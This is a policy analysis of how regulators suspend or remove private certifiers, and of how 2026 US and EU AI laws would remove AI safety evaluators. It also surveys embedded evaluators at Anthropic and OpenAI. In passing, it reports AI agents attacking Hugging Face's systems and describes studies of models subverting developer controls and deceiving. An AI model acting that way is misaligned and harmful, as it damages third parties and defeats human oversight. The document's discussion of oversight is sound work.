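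The CDM Executive Board suspended DNV after a spot check at DNV's Oslo office. The board's *List of non-conformities of DNV* (2008) describes a sample of five projects in which DNV lacked evidence that the named technical experts had contributed. Inspectors also found that the person who approved one verification was not qualified to do so. DNV replied that its own procedures did not require some of the missing records, but the board found those procedures unclear or not consistently followed.

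The case against SGS began with inconsistent information about one project. According to the CDM Executive Board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of Non-Conformities and Identified Corrective Actions* (2009), the board did not think the inconsistency had affected the number of credits issued, but it ordered a spot check, which found six faults. SGS's internal reviewers were missing problems in draft reports, and the company had approved staff for technical areas on "anecdotal evidences". SGS told the board it would finish its corrections by the end of October. The board suspended SGS anyway because nobody had yet checked the corrections.

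TÜV SÜD's faults related more directly to the purpose of verification. It had approved some projects even though it doubted that they needed carbon credits to go ahead. Credits from a project that would have gone ahead anyway do not represent an additional cut in emissions. The CDM Executive Board concluded in *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension* that this cast doubt on the company's ability to resist "undue pressure". An appeal panel had already found TÜV SÜD's objections unsubstantiated.

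In March 2009, after on-site assessments, the board renewed the accreditation of all three companies for three years. It had reinstated DNV only weeks earlier, and it suspended SGS less than six months later. The renewal assessments probably missed problems that later checks of projects revealed, though the companies may instead have deteriorated quickly.

### What happened to the queue

While suspended, SGS and TÜV SÜD could not submit new projects for registration or request new credits, but they could answer the board's questions about projects they had already submitted and continue work under existing contracts. DNV worked under a similar restriction. Clients who could wait therefore did not have to start again with another verifier.

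The restriction was still likely to cause delays. Holliday, in *DNV suspension hits CER issuance pipeline*, expected DNV's suspension to delay credits further but found the market robust. When the board suspended SGS, analysts said the price of credits might rise. These predictions do not show how long projects actually waited.

The board itself became concerned about the effect on clients. It recommended allowing future suspensions to apply only to individual offices or activities, and considering other penalties. This would spare clients whose projects had nothing to do with the fault.

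According to the CDM Accreditation Panel's *Thirty-fourth progress report* (2009), some sectors had three or fewer accredited verifiers around the end of 2008, which caused significant delays. The board then accredited several more, bringing the total to 27. Less than two weeks after the SGS suspension, the panel, which advises the board, concluded that suspending one or two verifiers would no longer limit clients' choice.

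That conclusion was too confident. The panel counted accredited companies, but a small new verifier does not have the staff of one that has handled almost half the market. The panel also had a "general concern" about whether verifiers and applicants met the competence requirements, so clients who left a suspended company might not have found a better one.

DNV and SGS had to correct their faults before the board would lift their suspensions, and SGS also had to pass an on-site check. The board reinstated DNV in less than three months but ordered monitoring of five randomly chosen projects. It reinstated SGS after about twelve weeks and continued to monitor the company's work. The board set a clearer penalty for TÜV SÜD, saying it would withdraw the company's accreditation if the corrections were inadequate or took longer than six months.

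The suspensions evidently made the companies change their procedures, but there is less evidence that their judgments improved. According to River Resource Hub's *DNV's Accreditation Reinstated*, the board reinstated DNV and, at the same meeting, rejected five projects the company had audited. DNV had probably audited them before its suspension, so the rejections are little evidence of how well its new procedures work. To measure improvement, the board would have needed to compare similar projects that DNV audited before and after the suspension.

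### Removing laboratories because of their owners

A regulator can also remove certifiers without finding fault with their work. In May 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates equipment that emits radio signals, adopted rules against recognising test laboratories that a "foreign adversary" owns or controls. Manufacturers need tests from a recognised laboratory before they can sell most electronic devices in the United States. That September, the FCC (2025) began proceedings against seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled. The recognition of four others had already expired.

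One of them, Telecommunication Technology Labs in Beijing, had contributed tests to thousands of device approvals since 2007. The lab acknowledged that the Chinese state owned it entirely but objected that the FCC had no evidence against the quality of its work. The FCC answered in its *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) that it had settled the policy question when it adopted the rules. It withdrew recognition in February 2026, five months after its first notice.

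Ownership is often easier to prove than poor work, but it can still be disputed. Broadband Breakfast reported that one laboratory claimed a German firm controlled it. Even if that was true, the rules might still have applied, because they cover any laboratory in which a prohibited entity holds at least 10% of the shares or votes.

Because the FCC did not allege faulty tests, it had little reason to reopen old approvals. It rejected only tests that the Beijing laboratory performed after the order. Manufacturers had to take new devices elsewhere but could still rely on earlier tests. Clients also had some warning, because the laboratories kept their recognition during the proceedings (Cooley, *FCC Acts in Campaign Against ‘Bad’ Equipment Test Labs*, 2025).

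False tests raise a harder problem, because excluding a laboratory's future tests would do nothing about devices that relied on its past ones. In June 2026, the FCC began proceedings against SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan that admitted to submitting reports with data copied from other reports. The FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) lists 33 device identifiers that apparently relied on identical reports, often for quite different products.

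By the end of April 2026 the FCC had refused or withdrawn recognition of 23 laboratories. The FCC (2026) then proposed a two-year phase-out of recognition for all laboratories in countries without a reciprocal agreement with the United States. It also created a faster review for devices tested in American laboratories or in countries with such agreements. The length of the phase-out suggests the agency does not expect other laboratories to absorb all this work at once.

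### A biofuel scheme that called itself irreplaceable

In March 2025 the International Sustainability and Carbon Certification scheme (ISCC) reported that the European Commission might suspend recognition of ISCC certification for waste-based biofuels for two and a half years. Officials were investigating alleged fraud in biofuel from China. ISCC's certificates help fuel suppliers prove that their products meet EU sustainability rules. According to ENGINE's *EU weighs ISCC-EU certification suspension amid biofuel fraud concerns* (2025), practically all the sustainable biofuel sold to ships had ISCC certification.

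ISCC told the energy news service Argus that other schemes "would not be able to fill the gap" and that fuel suppliers would struggle to meet their legal targets. The head of a biodiesel trade association said a suspension would affect thousands of companies. ISCC also objected that it had helped with the investigations, yet the Commission had singled it out.

A Commission spokeswoman said on 28 March that the Commission had not yet decided whether to suspend ISCC EU certification, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission not yet taken decision on suspension of ISCC EU certification*. Biofuels Digest's *ISCC clarifies EU investigations* (2025) reports that ISCC met the Commission on 4 April and afterwards complained that someone had publicised misrepresented information from a confidential committee meeting. These reports establish only that a proposal was under discussion, not whether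 ISCC's size protected it or whether the Commission ever intended to go ahead.

The Maritime Executive's *EU Scrutinizes Fraud in Certification of Biofuels* explains that even after a suspension, each member state could have chosen whether to accept ISCC certificates. Some fuel could then have stayed on the market, although suppliers might have faced different rules in each country.

### Can a certifier be too large to remove?

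ISCC's warning is one version of a more general argument that a regulator cannot credibly threaten to remove a certifier with a large market share. The argument has four premises:

1. The certifier's clients need valid certificates to operate.
2. Neither the agency nor rival certifiers could take over all those clients in time.
3. The disruption would do more harm than leaving the certifier in place.
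4. The certifier knows this, so the threat of removal gives it little reason to improve.

Clients are most vulnerable when they need continuous approval, as hospitals do to receive Medicare payments. They are less vulnerable when the regulator can leave past approvals in place. The FCC's decision did not take approved devices off the market, and the CDM's suspensions did not cancel registered projects. In such cases, removing a certifier mainly affects new work, which clients may be able to delay or take to another certifier.

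Whether other certifiers can take over in time depends on how much time the regulator allows and what it did beforehand. The Joint Commission's rivals might have to do about twelve years' work in eight months, which is impossible. But the CDM's board accredited more verifiers within a year, and Europe rebuilt its capacity over several years. A regulator can therefore make a large certifier easier to remove by authorising rivals early. It must also check that those rivals are competent, since joint audits in Europe found breaches at every notified body examined.

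The claim that losing a certifier would cause harm is the hardest to assess, and certifiers have an obvious interest in exaggerating that harm. The EU postponed its own safety rules because patients might have lost access to critical devices, whereas a delayed carbon credit mainly costs its owner money. The harm of keeping a certifier also varies. Incomplete records may be tolerable for a few months, but approving dangerous implants or fraudulent fuel is much worse.

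The CDM cases are strong evidence that large certifiers cannot ignore every threat. Two companies that had each handled close to half of their market lost the right to submit new work, and both made changes to get it back. But the board suspended them only temporarily, so the cases do not show that it could have managed without them permanently.

The argument is therefore sound against immediately revoking a dominant certifier's recognition when its clients need continuous approval and the regulator has no replacement ready. It does not justify leaving that certifier's powers unchanged.

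### Suspension and narrower scope

When a regulator cannot revoke a large certifier's recognition, it can suspend the certifier or remove some of its functions. Suspension requires much less fallback capacity than revocation, because most clients can wait for the certifier to return. Removing only some functions also moves fewer clients to rivals. European authorities used both measures against notified bodies after the PIP breast implant scandal, and the European Commission reported only one complete removal.

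These measures have limits. DNV and SGS were each suspended for about three months or less. The two and a half years reported for ISCC would have been much closer to revocation for its clients, because few could have waited that long. Narrowing a certifier's scope can also cause a shortage if few rivals perform the function it loses, such as assessing active implants.

A suspended certifier may also fail to correct its faults. The regulator must then reinstate it anyway, extend the suspension or revoke its recognition. The CDM board's six-month limit for TÜV SÜD made revocation an explicit threat, but the threat was credible only if other verifiers could eventually do the company's work. Suspension therefore reduces the need for fallback capacity without removing it, and a regulator should use the time to prepare rivals to take over if the certifier does not correct its faults.

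In the United States, CMS can put a hospital accreditor on probation but cannot suspend it. If it could, suspending the Joint Commission for three months would delay roughly 220 inspections, assuming the commission inspects about 2,670 hospitals once every three years. CMS would need a way to extend the deemed status of the hospitals affected by the delay, but that would be a far smaller task than finding new accreditors for all 2,670.

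## How AI laws provide for removing private evaluators

California, Illinois and Connecticut passed laws on private AI evaluators in 2026. None of their schemes had started by early December, so the statutes are the best guide to how a state might remove an evaluator. The California and Connecticut laws let officials remove evaluators and list reasons for doing so. Illinois requires audits but does not recognise auditors, so it has no recognition to withdraw. None of the three laws has rules on who would take over a removed evaluator's work or what would happen to its earlier assessments. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on both, but they do not cover general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

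### Optional assessments in California

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates the designation "independent verification organization" (IVO) for AI auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency recognizes as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for choosing IVOs and to develop procedures for suspending or terminating them, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

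Developers do not have to use an IVO. A developer that does can pay the IVO "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result, so it cannot offer a bonus for a good report. But the developer can still switch to a more lenient IVO, as a hospital can switch accreditors.

An earlier version of the bill would have set up a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The final act leaves the work to an existing agency and appropriates no money for it.

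The agency will have a stronger sanction under a second law, AB 1405. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. People can report an auditor's misconduct through the registry, and the agency can investigate. It can remove an auditor for a violation and refer the case to the state's attorney general. Removal would bar the auditor from selling any audit the law covers, whereas an auditor that lost only its IVO designation could still sell audits.

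Legislators weakened AB 1405's conflict-of-interest rules before passing it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while taking part in the audit. It also bans audits by anyone whose interests or relationships could reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois and a pilot in Connecticut

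Illinois was the first state to require such audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check, among other things, that it is following the plan.

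Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no official approves auditors in advance. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in the safety of advanced models. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result.

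Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) directs the Department of Consumer Protection to run a pilot with no more than five independent verification organizations (IVOs). The section takes effect on 1 October 2027, and the pilot ends in March 2031. Each applicant proposes which harms it will cover, how much risk is acceptable and how it will measure that risk. Developers can then choose to have their models verified.

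Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), required a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether an IVO framework would be feasible. An earlier version, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), would have set up an IVO scheme under the state's IT agency. A draft considered in the same session (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) called for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but the enacted law contains no such rules.

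Legislators elsewhere have introduced similar bills. Ohio's *H. B. No. 628* would create a licence for IVOs, and a Minnesota bill would create a licence and an advisory council. New York's *Assembly Bill 11636* (2026) would provide for third-party checks on developers' compliance with the state's AI safety rules. It went to committee on 29 July 2026.

### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have required large developers to be audited every six months by federally licensed IVOs. The head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would have issued and revoked the licences. The draft never had legal force, but its provisions on removal are more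 detailed than those in any of the state laws.

Obernolte and Trahan put forward a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), an under secretary at the Commerce Department would license and oversee IVOs. Under the bill, as BillTrack50 summarises it, large developers would need annual independent audits, and very large ones would also need continuing assessments by an IVO.

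The bill went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, one of its cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee to consider it in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). But as of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

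| Law or proposal | Grounds for removal | Evidence the government receives | Who takes over | Earlier assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Six matters the agency's procedures must consider | Annual reports on methods, funding and governance | No rule | No rule |
| Connecticut pilot | Five grounds, at the commissioner's discretion | Annual reports and shared data | No rule | No rule |
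| Illinois | None, since the state does not recognise auditors | Redacted audit reports | An auditor the developer chooses | No rule |
| June 2026 federal draft | Seven findings that require revocation | All audit reports, with extra audits if needed | No rule | No rule on validity |
| EU AI Act | Failure to meet requirements or fulfil duties | The national authority's investigation | Another notified body | Can stay valid for nine months, with extensions |

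### Grounds for removal

California's agency must consider six matters when it writes its procedures for suspending or terminating IVOs:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in an application, audit report or required disclosure
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that raises reasonable doubts about integrity, objectivity or competence
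- lapses in cybersecurity

None of these automatically ends a designation. The agency has to decide how serious a failing must be, how long an IVO has to correct it, and whether the IVO gets a hearing. The list also covers an evaluator's conduct more than the accuracy of its results. If an honest IVO with good records overlooked a dangerous capability, the agency would probably have to argue that the mistake cast doubt on the IVO's competence.

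Under Connecticut's law, the commissioner can suspend or revoke an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO's programme was supposed to prevent, and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the programme. The second condition protects a careful evaluator from losing its approval over an accident that no reasonable test would have predicted. But the commissioner may also remove an IVO because its participation is no longer "in the public interest", a power nearly as broad as the FAA's over its examiners. The section does not mention a hearing, although general administrative law may require one.

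The federal draft would have been stricter. It would have required the head of the center to revoke an IVO's licence after finding that models the IVO had verified did not achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", even if the models had harmed nobody and the IVO had used the best available methods. The draft defines mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and competent officials could easily disagree about that balance. An official reluctant to remove the only suitable evaluator could avoid making the finding, so revocation might have been discretionary in practice.

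The draft would also have required revocation if advances in technology made an evaluator's methods obsolete. This ground does not imply misconduct, and it is particularly relevant to AI, where a test adequate for one model may be too weak for its successor. Giving such an evaluator time to develop better methods would usually be more sensible than revoking its licence at once. Another clause refers to a power to suspend IVOs, but the draft does not explain how that power would fit with mandatory revocation.

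In Illinois, the attorney general can act only against the developer. A developer that fails to obtain an audit "as required" by the act faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general could presumably argue that an audit by an unqualified auditor did not meet this requirement. This would let Illinois reject an auditor's work indirectly, but it would punish the developer and leave the auditor free to work for others.

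### What evidence officials would have

None of the three states requires officials to repeat an evaluator's tests, the way Medicare's state inspectors repeated hospital inspections. California will not automatically receive the assessments either. Each IVO must submit an annual report, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation, that summarises its methods and describes changes to its governance, funding or application details. Unless the agency's rules require more, it could learn from these reports that an IVO had a new source of money, but not that it had missed a serious risk. Complaints through the AB 1405 registry may provide some of the missing information, especially since that law also protects auditors' employees who report wrongdoing.

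In Illinois, a developer will have to publish a redacted copy of each audit report and send it to the state within 30 days of receiving the report. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. Officials could compare these reports to see which auditors were less thorough.

Regulators would find it harder to check whether an auditor had reached the right conclusion. A developer can protect its secrets by requiring an auditor to review material on the developer's premises and by restricting note-taking and copying. These restrictions may be necessary for model weights or details of dangerous capabilities, but they could leave an auditor with few records like those the EPA used against Genscape.

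Connecticut's IVOs must share data with the department and submit annual reports. The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the section takes effect. It must approve the IVOs first, so it may have at most one annual report from each. It would then recommend whether to extend the programme before it had much evidence about whether any evaluators were lenient.

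The federal draft came closest to providing for second inspections like those in the hospital system. The center could have ordered an extra audit to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But the developer would have obtained this audit, and the draft did not require the developer to use a different IVO. If the same IVO were rehired, a second favourable result would show only that it was consistent. The center would also have had little time to build a record. Regular audits were to begin within a year of enactment, and the scheme would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, leaving time for about five audits of each developer.

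### Replacing an evaluator

California could remove an IVO with little disruption because IVO assessments are voluntary. A developer whose IVO lost its designation could keep operating while it looked for another. But a developer unhappy with a strict IVO could also stop using one altogether.

Illinois developers need an audit every year, so they could not wait indefinitely to replace an auditor. But since the state does not license auditors, a developer could hire any other qualified firm immediately. In practice, developers would be limited by how many competent firms had time to do the work.

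Connecticut's cap of five evaluators may make it harder to replace one that loses approval. Applicants choose which harms to cover, so one might test for privacy violations and another for physical injury. If the only evaluator covering a particular harm lost its approval, the other four might not be able to take over. The department could approve a new applicant to fill the vacancy, but the law sets no timetable. The law does require the department's evaluation to recommend legislation on reciprocity with other states where appropriate, and such legislation might eventually let Connecticut use evaluators approved elsewhere.

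The federal draft would have created the most serious problem. A developer without a licensed IVO when its six-monthly audit was due could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft provided no grace period for a developer whose evaluator had just lost its licence, although officials could have added one by regulation. Without a grace period, officials would have had a strong reason not to revoke a widely used evaluator's licence. The FRONTIER Act would make the government less dependent on evaluators in one respect. According to BillTrack50, it would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but these orders would not provide an evaluator to assess the model.

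### Assessments by a removed evaluator

An audit may still matter in court after the auditor loses its designation. In California, if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This depends on how the auditor did the audit, not on whether it still has its designation. A developer could therefore cite an audit by an IVO that the state later terminated, and the other side could use the termination to attack the audit.

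Connecticut limits such evidence more tightly. A developer can use verification only in private lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, and only for harms within the IVO's approved scope. The developer cannot use verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the evaluator or ignored a required correction.

The law has no equivalent rule for cases where the evaluator was at fault. It defines an IVO as an entity approved as part of the pilot, but does not specify when the approval must be in force. A court might accept a verification issued while the IVO was still approved, or it might decide that revocation made the evidence inadmissible. A developer that had relied on the evaluator in good faith could reasonably argue for the first reading, and someone injured by a badly tested model would have an equally understandable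 reason to prefer the second.

In Connecticut, an IVO must also have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use, and for suspending the verification if necessary. If the state removes the IVO, the law does not transfer these tasks to anyone. The verification could then remain in effect with no one required to reassess the model.

Under the federal draft, an IVO that held a licence when it audited a model would have been immune from almost all lawsuits over a later catastrophe, even if it had since lost the licence. The only exception was for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the injured person would have had to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The draft did not settle whether the audit would remain valid after the IVO lost its licence.

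A practical argument for this immunity is that few evaluators could afford to pay for a catastrophe, and liability might keep them out of the market, as it kept out most fuel auditors. But immunity would also remove most of the financial cost of careless work, so regulators would have to rely more on the threat of revocation.

### The European Union's rules for notified bodies

Articles 36 and 37 of the EU's AI Act cover these problems in much more detail. If a national authority has good reason to think that a notified body is not meeting its obligations, it must investigate and hear the body's response. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The European Commission can also investigate and ask the country to act. If the country does not, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself. This gives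 some protection against a national authority that is too close to its own certifiers.

The body must tell its clients within 10 days, and the authority must make sure someone keeps the body's files. Within three months, the authority must report on how the decision affects existing certificates. It must also require the body to suspend or withdraw any certificates the body should not have issued.

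After a full withdrawal, the other certificates stay valid for nine months if two conditions hold. The authority in the AI provider's country must confirm that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Another notified body must also agree in writing to take immediate responsibility for the systems and complete its assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. The authority can extend the certificates by three months at a time, up to a total of 12 months. If the body is only suspended, its certificates can remain valid on easier terms, such as a finding of no risk and a timetable for corrections.

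These rules settle the questions that the American laws leave open, but they depend on another certifier being willing to take over. If AI assessments take as long as those for medical devices, that certifier could struggle to meet the 12-month deadline.

The rules also cover relatively few AI systems. Notified bodies mainly assess AI in products that already need outside approval under EU law, and some biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied recognised technical standards. Providers assess most other high-risk systems themselves, including those used for hiring or credit scoring. General-purpose models come under separate rules, which the Commission enforces directly. Notified bodies therefore do not approve the kind of model that Illinois wants auditors to examine, so removing a notified body would not affect those models.

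The EU has also delayed when most of these certificates will matter. The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but the main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Supporters and objectors

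The non-profit Fathom has been a leading advocate of IVOs, which it describes as independent, expert-led bodies that check whether AI systems meet safety standards (Fathom, 2026). According to the California Senate's analysis, Fathom is the source of SB 813. After Connecticut's legislature approved the state's pilot, Fathom said the system was "being built, starting in Connecticut, right now", although the relevant section does not take effect until October 2027.

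Sponsors of SB 813 present its voluntary design as an advantage. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes a "voluntary flexible framework" that would give the public independent assessments without waiting for Congress. A voluntary scheme lets the state learn which methods work before it depends on them. But the developers most likely to volunteer may be those that expect to do well, so a good record under SB 813 would not show that IVOs could handle a reluctant client.

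In Illinois, AI companies supported compulsory audits, and the bill requiring them passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). Legislators had amended the bill after the AI developer Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and others raised concerns. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that the changes clarified auditors' qualifications, what an audit should cover and how to protect confidential information.

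The technology trade group CCIA argued that no credible system of independent auditors yet existed and that the timetable was tight, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Supporters could reply that firms have little reason to enter the market until the law creates demand for audits. That may well be true, but new firms also need time to become competent. CCIA's objection applies to removal as well as to the start date, because if only two or three firms were ready in 2028, officials would find it hard to reject any of them.

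The main dispute over the federal proposals has been whether to override state laws. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says a national standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations, and the June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Republican congressman Chip Roy called overriding state law a "non-starter". A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

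Illinois has already prepared for a federal audit system. Its emergency management agency can designate a federal law as equivalent to the Illinois act if, among other things, that law requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. Developers that declare they will follow the federal law, and do so, count as complying with the Illinois act. If the federal law later falls short, the agency must update its guidance. Illinois can therefore stop relying on a federal audit system, but it has no procedure for removing an individual auditor.

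## What a state would need before relying on private AI evaluators

The American laws of 2026 let officials remove an AI evaluator but don't require anyone to take over its work. Any replacement would come from the small group of non-profits and companies that now test AI systems at the developers' invitation and largely on their terms. Before relying on these evaluators, a state needs to know when to remove one, how to tell whether its conclusions are right, and who else could do the tests.

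### Who evaluates advanced AI now

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced AI. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require some redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two further evaluators, SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Under the independence standard it sets, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

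METR had already been working at Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewing about 15 people and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

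Readers cannot check that estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted material. The public therefore knows that important evidence is missing, but not whether it supports the conclusions.

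OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers four assessors, each with a separate task:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions.
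- Transluce is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of the employee level that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce agrees that its own access falls short, writing in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will see a handful of models and selected records and that OpenAI will decide whether they get more.

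| Assessment | Staff and time | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Can redact any non-public information |
| METR at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Three people for six days | Can redact any non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people for four months | Can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
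| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | Can request redactions; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

These terms are better for evaluators than the ones OpenAI described a year earlier. Under the contracts quoted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors had to submit their work for approval before publishing it. Transluce now controls its report's conclusions and can disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

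### Money, relationships and shared evaluators

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research then investigated the agents' behaviour in the six-day assessment shown in the table. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Stan (2026) adds in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the investigators used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

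METR could not easily have done the work without OpenAI's credits, and an evaluator that depends on a developer in this way has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The credits do not show that OpenAI bought a favourable report. But METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

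The same concern shaped an earlier project, in which METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment.

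Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the industry and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges is right about authority, and a state could change that by giving evaluators a legal right of access. But METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed a warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself.

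Removing one evaluator could disrupt several developers at once, because developers share evaluators. METR has assessed four of the largest developers and now has staff working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. SecureBio has also contributed to assessments at both. This sharing does let evaluators learn from several companies.

### What public evaluators could do

The UK AI Security Institute is probably the best-equipped public evaluator. In 2025 it reported having more than 100 technical staff, a budget of about £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The government founded it in 2023 without giving it legal power to demand models, so it has relied on developers agreeing to let it test them before release.

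The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. If it had to pay for computing at the rate METR used credits at OpenAI, 25 such inquiries would have used up the whole sum, leaving nothing for staff. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary. In spring 2026, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, called the state of government testing "broken" and reported that CAISI was about to get a new director, Chris Fall.

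The European Commission has more legal power. Under the AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 such experts in June 2026. A panel of experts is useful for advice and short investigations, but it is not a permanent testing staff.

Governments need no permission to test a model that anyone can download. CAISI did this in 2025 with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But such a test comes too late to prevent the release, and some tests require more than a copy of the model. OpenAI ran its own experiments to find out how dangerous its downloadable model gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it for harmful purposes. It asked outsiders to review the method, explaining that few organisations outside the major developers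 had the infrastructure and expertise to do this kind of testing.

A public body can save some preparation by using tools private evaluators have already built. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), at least one government unit uses Hawk, the software METR released for running large numbers of tests. A government would still need people able to design suitable tests and interpret the results.

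### Which triggers should be automatic?

An automatic trigger is useful because officials may hesitate to remove an evaluator that several developers need. It works best for facts that officials can establish quickly and that would be serious whatever the circumstances, such as an evaluator reporting tests that nobody ran, hiding a financial stake in the developer, or refusing to hand over records. Even then, the automatic result should be suspension with a prompt hearing, since the evaluator may dispute the facts.

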